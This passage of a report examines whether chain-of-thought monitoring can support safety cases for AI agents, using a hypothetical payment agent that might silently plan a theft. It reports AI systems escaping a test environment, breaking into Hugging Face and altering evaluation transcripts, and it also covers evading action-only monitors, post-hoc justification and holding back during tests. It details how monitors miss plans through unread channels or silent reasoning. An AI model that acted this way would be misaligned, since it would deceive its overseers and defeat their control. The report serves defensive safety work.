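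Suppliers differ in how much access they give to a model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, Anthropic returned reasoning in separate blocks, Google displayed it in a console but gave software less direct access, and OpenAI returned only summaries and a token count. A company that used OpenAI's models would have to rely on OpenAI to monitor the full text.

Many workflows require the agent to fill in a justification field with each decision. If the decision comes first on the form, the justification cannot have helped produce it, because a model generates each token from the ones before it. Asking for a justification can still affect the decision. In *Post-Reasoning* (2026), three open models answered first and then wrote a justification, a confidence statement or a summary. They did best when told in advance to justify the answer. Since the answer came first,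 any benefit must have come from computation that did not appear in the text.

Putting the field first lets the model use what it writes, but it may already have reached a decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, to predict whether two small open models would call a tool. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then altered the internal numbers to push the models towards or away from a tool call. The strongest alteration flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and task, and the models often justified the new decision in their written reasoning. In one case, a model whose only tool was a volume control first explained that it could not play a song. After the change, it argued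 that setting the volume to 100 was the right response.

A probe's success does not prove that the model's decision is final. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) probed a model just before it mentioned a wrong candidate in its reasoning. One probe identified the candidate the model was about to mention 97% of the time, but a probe for the final answer was right only 22% of the time, close to chance. With another model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next mention. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' models, the early reading matched the one at the end of the reasoning over 80% of the time, so some decisions may have changed in between.

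Other decisions clearly form late. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that on school arithmetic, two small models could give fewer than 4% of the answers they eventually got right after the first step of reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) also found a late decision in a model that chooses when to act. When a decision forms probably depends on the task, since a model can often recognise a suitable tool at once but has to work out a sum. By contrast, *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes models that keep writing reasoning after they are confident of the answer.

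The payment company should therefore first ask for the values the decision needs. Fields for the balance after payment and the next bill it must cover are more useful than a field for reasons, because software can check both values. Testers could replace the projected balance with a negative number and see whether the agent still makes the payment. If it does, the decision does not depend on that field.

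### More reasoning, at a price

A higher reasoning-effort setting usually produces longer text, which tends to be easier to monitor, but it does not guarantee reasoning for every decision. *Beyond Training* notes that with Anthropic's adaptive setting, the model decides when and how much to think, and customers cannot predict this precisely. The company could hold any payment that arrives with an empty chain of thought. Requiring a minimum length would only encourage padding.

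Most of these safeguards make agents slower or less capable. Anthropic estimates that calling ten tools directly uses about ten times as many tokens as calling them from a script that returns a summary. On a project-management test with 75 tools, scripts cut billed input tokens by about 38% without reducing accuracy. But in customer-service tasks with one or two tool calls per turn, scripts raised costs by about 8% and did not improve scores. A script saves little when the model has to consider each result before making the next call, so staged release would remove much of the financial reason for using one.

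Accuracy is a bigger concern, judging by how much worse models did without a computer to run their programs. The company can avoid much of that loss of accuracy by writing and checking the difficult calculation itself, then giving the agent a narrow function that runs it. This works for cash forecasts, which change little from week to week. It would work much less well for a research or programming agent, which mostly has to write new programs.

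## Judging whether a deployment supports the claim

After the payment company has tested its model, split the work and restricted the tools, it still has to show that the results support its claim, in a form others can check. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for developers of the most capable models to explain why their systems are safe enough. The proposal did not cover companies that build products on those models, although their choices of tools, storage and handoffs can determine whether a claim like the payment company's is true.

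### Four premises

The company claims that its agent cannot plan the twelve-week theft without writing text in which the monitor would recognise the plan. That follows if four premises are true:

1. The harm has high serial demand.
2. The model cannot meet that demand silently.
3. No unread channel carries the work.
4. The text that remains reveals the plan.

The argument for high serial demand has to start with a precise description of the harm. "Theft" is too broad because it includes paying one false invoice, but "diverting at least $30,000 over twelve weeks while paying every genuine bill on time" is specific enough to analyse. Good evidence would be a written analysis of the shortest route and a serious attempt by outsiders to find a shorter one, such as by writing a program that plans the theft in a few parallel rounds. A single working shortcut defeats the premise, as does a usable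 recipe in the model's training data or the agent's files. A failed search for shortcuts is only moderate evidence, since the model may have learned one that the searchers missed.

To show that the model cannot meet the demand silently, the company needs it to fail the harmless scheduling puzzle repeatedly under the most favourable conditions the company can provide. As with the monitor's misses, 300 failures in a row would put the model's success rate below about 1%, and about 3,000 would put it below 0.1%, provided the puzzles have too many possible answers for guessing to matter. A low opaque serial depth is evidence that the model cannot meet the demand silently, but it is not proof. Reliable silent success on puzzles of the same length would show that it can. Any sign that the model holds back during tests would make its failures much weaker evidence.

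To support the premise that the agent has no unread channels, the company needs its supplier's written answers about caches and memory, a list of every place the agent can store something, and tests showing that changing a handoff changes the payments. A shared file or a calculation hidden inside a program can make the premise false. Even a complete log is an unread channel if no monitor reads it. The premise can also fail if the supplier returns only summaries of the model's reasoning, unless the supplier monitors the full text itself.

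The log also has to be unaltered. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that the agents had successfully altered roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The alterations were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. The payment company should therefore record the agent's text somewhere the agent cannot write to.

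The planted-preference tests check whether the text reveals the plan. The premise fails if the monitor recognises a cash forecast but not which supplier the forecast favours. It also fails in practice if the monitor raises the alarm only after the money has left the account.

These premises are not equally secure, and the weakest one largely determines the risk. Let q be the chance that the agent can plan the theft silently, u the chance that the work passes through an unread channel, and m the chance that the monitor misses a plan in the text. If the agent attempts the theft, the chance that nobody sees the plan is at most

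q + u + m

If q is 20% and the other two are 1% each, the limit is 22%. A perfect monitor would reduce it only to 21%, so the company would do better to spend its money on making the plan harder to form.

### Schulz's roadmap and OpenAI's guidelines

Julian Schulz's *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* builds a similar case from two parts. The developer shows that the model cannot cause the harm without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor can detect any dangerous ability that the chain of thought adds. Schulz follows an earlier classification of safety cases by the reason they give for expecting no catastrophe:

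- Inability: the system could not cause one.
- Control: safeguards would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the system would reliably choose not to.
- Deference: a trusted AI vouches for it.

Schulz's argument about the model without its chain of thought is an inability argument, while monitoring the agent at work supports a control argument. If only another AI can understand the text, the case may also depend on deference.

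Schulz's test gives the model the dangerous task without a chain of thought and records whether it succeeds, so it needs no separate estimate of D and no conversion of minutes into steps. This is simpler and may be enough for a single model, but a pass or fail does not show how close a failing model came to succeeding. A company that knows its model can silently plan five weeks out of twelve has some idea of its margin, and can look for ways to make the remaining weeks depend more on one another. The four-premise case also treats tools, files and messages separately, because an agent can put intermediate results in many places besides its chain of thought.

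Schulz's case doesn't require the chain of thought to be a faithful account of everything the model computes. The model may include irrelevant reasoning, or reason about harmless work without writing it down, as long as it cannot reason its way to the harm without alerting the monitor. Evidence that models invent justifications for easy answers therefore does not refute the case. Bürger and colleagues' diagnosis experiment is a harder problem, because the model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer and still left out something that influenced that answer.

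The standard of proof is stricter when a monitor is used after release. A deployed agent may read almost anything, including research on how models evade monitors, so Schulz would accept a model's failure to evade the monitor as evidence only if testers had given the model every kind of help a prompt can provide. Developers who use a monitor only in tests before release can control what the model reads, and people can check more of the text by hand. The payment agent has to meet the stricter standard because it reads documents from outsiders every week.

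Schulz also describes how a case could slowly weaken after approval. If developers keep correcting the faults their monitor detects, more and more of the remaining faults will be ones it cannot detect, even if nobody trains the model against the monitor. The payment company would create the same problem if it rewrote the agent's instructions after every alarm. It could guard against this by keeping some planted-preference tests that it never uses to choose between versions.

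Even a successful case would cover only one harm. Schulz notes that we need a separate argument for any route to catastrophe that doesn't require monitorable reasoning. For the payment agent, the list of approved bank accounts has to protect against the false invoice and the forged instructions.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, gives guidelines for a related but different kind of case. It calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, covering technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

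OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, extends the approach from training to use. It covers isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during use by staff, and protection against misuse and misalignment during use by customers. Monitorability is one part of this argument, though OpenAI calls it "a core pillar" of its safety cases.

The payment company cannot rely on OpenAI's safety case alone, because OpenAI does not know which files the company's workers share or whether the cash forecast reveals a favoured supplier. The company can supply most of the evidence about serial demand and unread channels in its own workflow. It can also test what the model can do silently, but it needs OpenAI's account of the architecture and training because it does not know, for example, how many times the model loops through its layers.

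### A plan that would take a person four hours

Suppose that planning the theft would take a person four hours. In the fit that included ten invented benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon was 18.7 minutes, so the plan is almost thirteen times as long as the tasks that Astra silently solves half the time. That looks like a comfortable margin. But the fitted curve is shallow, with a slope of 0.554 per natural-log unit of time, and it gives

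P(silent success) = 1 / (1 + (240/18.7)^0.554) ≈ 0.20

The same curve gives the task lengths at which silent success becomes rarer:

| Chance of silent success | Time a person would need |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18.7 minutes |
| 20% | About 4 hours |
| 10% | About 16 hours |
| 5% | About 63 hours |
| 1% | About 1,250 hours |
| 0.1% | About 81,000 hours |

A task of 1,250 hours is roughly seven months of full-time work, and one of 81,000 hours is about forty years.

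This calculation is only an illustration, and it extrapolates far beyond the data. Nobody has tested Astra on a 1,250-hour task, and there is no particular reason to expect a curve fitted mostly to short questions to keep its shape for months of work. Even at four hours, the fit depends heavily on the invented benchmarks. The real chance of silently planning a four-hour theft could be far below 20%, especially if the plan consists mostly of dependent choices. It could also be higher if most of the four hours is spent reading invoices.

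A 50% horizon is not a safety limit, because a model is still expected to succeed at half the tasks of that length. The horizon is useful for comparing models, but a safety case depends on the rare successes on much longer tasks, and the slope of the curve affects those at least as much as the horizon does. With the horizon fixed at 18.7 minutes, a slope of 1 would give a 7% chance of success at four hours, and a slope of 2 would give 0.6%. Without the invented benchmarks, the fit had a horizon of 2.5 hours and a slope of 0.28, which gives 47%. Even a horizon of three minutes, like GPT-5.5's, would leave an 8% chance if the slope were 0.554.

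The 20% figure is also ambiguous. It could mean that Astra has a one-in-five chance at every four-hour task, so ten independent attempts would produce at least one success 89% of the time. It could also mean that Astra always solves a fifth of such tasks and never solves the rest, in which case the risk depends on whether the theft is one of the tasks it can solve. An average over mathematics, puzzles and code cannot show which meaning is correct, so the company has to test payment plans directly.

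A low chance per attempt may still add up to too much risk over many attempts. If an agent had a 1% chance each week of silently forming a workable plan, and the weeks were independent, it would have about a 41% chance of doing so at least once in a year. The company should therefore set a limit on the risk for the whole period of use, then calculate the success rate it can accept in one test.

### When the case expires

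A safety case applies to one configuration, and several ordinary changes can invalidate it:

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to do before relying on the case again |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model update | The model cannot plan silently, and its text reveals the plan | Repeat the silent puzzles and the planted-preference tests |
| Longer context | The silent limit still holds with more text to compute over | Repeat the silent puzzles at the new length, with filler |
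| New tool, or wider access for an old one | The plan still needs many steps from the model, and nothing carries them unread | Try to plan the theft with the tool, and update the list of places the agent can store things |
| Changed training, including the company's own fine-tuning | The model still writes readable reasoning and cannot plan silently | Repeat both sets of tests and compare the text with saved examples |
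| Undisclosed architecture or an undisclosed change to it | The depth figure is right, and nothing passes through a cache | Get new answers from the supplier, or drop the architectural evidence |
| Publication of a recipe for the harm | The model has to work out the plan itself | Reassess D, and add the recipe to the prompt in tests |

A supplier can make some of these changes without telling the deployer, such as updating a model under the same product name or raising the number of loops. The contract should therefore require notice, and the deployer should rerun a small set of silent puzzles every week. A sudden jump in scores would be a warning even if the supplier had announced no change.

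The case should also have an expiry date. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of research by the UK AI Security Institute, notes that people do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some loss of oversight could go unnoticed. After Astra, past trends are a poor guide for setting the date. Letting the case stand for a few months, or until the model changes if that is sooner, seems more defensible than letting it stand for a year.

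A company that decides in advance what margin it needs will find it harder to explain away a bad result. For example, it might decide to stop relying on the case if the model can solve the eight-week version of its puzzle without writing out its reasoning, even though the theft takes twelve weeks. The agent could then keep working, but a person would have to approve its payments, or the bank would enforce a limit low enough for the company to absorb the loss.

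### Disagreement over continued reliance

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities for *Loss of Oversight*, the institute's May 2026 warning. They concluded that oversight now depends on properties that AI systems merely happen to have, such as reasoning in human-readable text, and that many of these will probably erode unless developers intervene. They identified more than twenty ways this could happen and rated how likely and how severe each one is. A rating of "likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem becomes as severe as stated before AI fully automates AI research.

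These ratings are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed about important points, including whether models that reason in internal numbers will become the norm. But the institute's later test results were broadly consistent with the ratings.

*Loss of Oversight* describes the chain of thought as the most informative signal currently available to monitors. Monitors could instead watch only a model's actions, but this provides a minimum level of oversight and works best when a harmful action looks harmful. Methods that examine a model's internal numbers range from simple probes, which some companies have begun to use in production, to experimental techniques that are not ready for broad safety-critical use. Training models to be more honest is another option, but it is at an early stage, and experts disagree about whether the honesty would carry over to real work.

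In December the AI Security Institute judged that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. As 凤凰网科技 reports, it still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. In the institute's simulated tests, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did, although the monitor caught nearly all attempts that required the most complex operations. This fits the idea that complicated harms leave more to see, but it also means simpler harms need another safeguard.

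OpenAI still relies on written reasoning while saying that it is becoming less reliable. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced more chain-of-thought monitoring, while the company's largest reinforcement learning run waited for validated safeguards. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI warned that similar declines in future models would soon leave the company much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *An Alien Mind* (2026), a commentary on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, summarises Pachocki's position as being that OpenAI will hold back further scaling if necessary but cannot solve the problem alone, and that enforcing formal safety standards will require international coordination.

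This position is consistent if OpenAI would stop relying on the text once it became too weak. Outsiders cannot check that without knowing what OpenAI counts as too weak. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) observes that models may be getting safer while they get harder to monitor. A better-behaved model would need less monitoring, but OpenAI's defence is somewhat circular because part of its evidence that Astra behaves well came from monitoring the model's chain of thought.

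Some researchers think competent monitoring is still workable, and they can point to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's report said that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Monitoring was not running at the time, so, as Henry puts it, it "wasn't tried and found wanting". OpenAI is judging its own system in retrospect, but its claim is believable for an operation that left about 1,300 transcripts. The claim is much less informative about a plan that takes a few minutes of thought and could fit in a single forward pass.

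Training might also restore some of the monitorability that models have lost. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Bakker and Anwar propose rewarding a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output, measured by mutual information. The method uses no monitor and no labels for bad behaviour, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. It improved monitorability in all three models that researchers had deliberately made less monitorable: one by compressing its chain of thought, one by training it against a monitor, and one by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents. In models that nobody had degraded, it made unsafe responses easier for monitors to predict.

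These results are encouraging for the premise that text reveals the plan, but they do not affect the premise that the model cannot plan silently, because training a model to write informative text does not remove its ability to work without it. The payment agent's text might accurately predict the next payment and still leave out why one supplier always gets paid first. Bakker and Anwar's method strengthens the model's propensity to write informative text, but a safety case built on necessity would also need evidence that the model cannot plan silently.

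Other commentators think the margin is largely gone, or that developers are giving it up. Mowshowitz calls Astra's lack of monitorability alarming. Marcus (2026) argued in *Red Alert*, just before Astra's release, that OpenAI was about to cross a safety red line and that its new techniques might make monitoring difficult or impossible. Later evidence on Astra gives his worry some support, though it does not show that architecture was the main cause. The pessimists are probably right about Astra for tasks that take people a few minutes, but OpenAI's experiment with secret mathematics problems is evidence that some margin remains for plans that need thousands of tokens of working. The dispute is partly about whether harm from short tasks or from long plans matters more, which a deployer has to decide for its own system.

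### Proposals for disclosure and limits

Most of the proposed remedies would give outsiders better information. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum recommended that developers create standard monitorability evaluations and, where appropriate, publish the results in model cards, the documents that accompany a release. It also wanted the scores to guide development. For example, a company might reject an algorithm that made a model slightly more capable but made its chain of thought much harder to read.

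The Forum did not recommend publishing the chains of thought themselves, because developers might then feel pressure to tidy them up for the public. A supplier can still give a deployer's monitor private access, which is what the payment company needs.

In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight depends on, preserve those properties by design, and invest in other methods as fallbacks. Regular reports would help deployers most if they included the silent success rate on tasks of several lengths, showing how steeply that rate changes with length as well as the horizon. Redwood Research's proposed reports on architectural depth would add information that customers cannot measure themselves.

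OpenAI has since suggested going beyond disclosure. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it wants to limit how far future systems can exceed human abilities and have developers show at each new threshold that they have adequate safeguards. The first check would assess how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI would use perplexity and other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity is worth tracking because it is related to silent reasoning, but it would help determine only when a check is due, not whether the model should pass. The proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

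O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that gains in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI systems. A company could accept that principle and still release a model like Astra, because the principle sets no numerical limit. An enforceable limit would have to specify a set of tasks, the highest acceptable rate of silent success on them, the test conditions and who runs the test. It would also have to specify what happens to a model that fails, including whether existing customers must stop using it.
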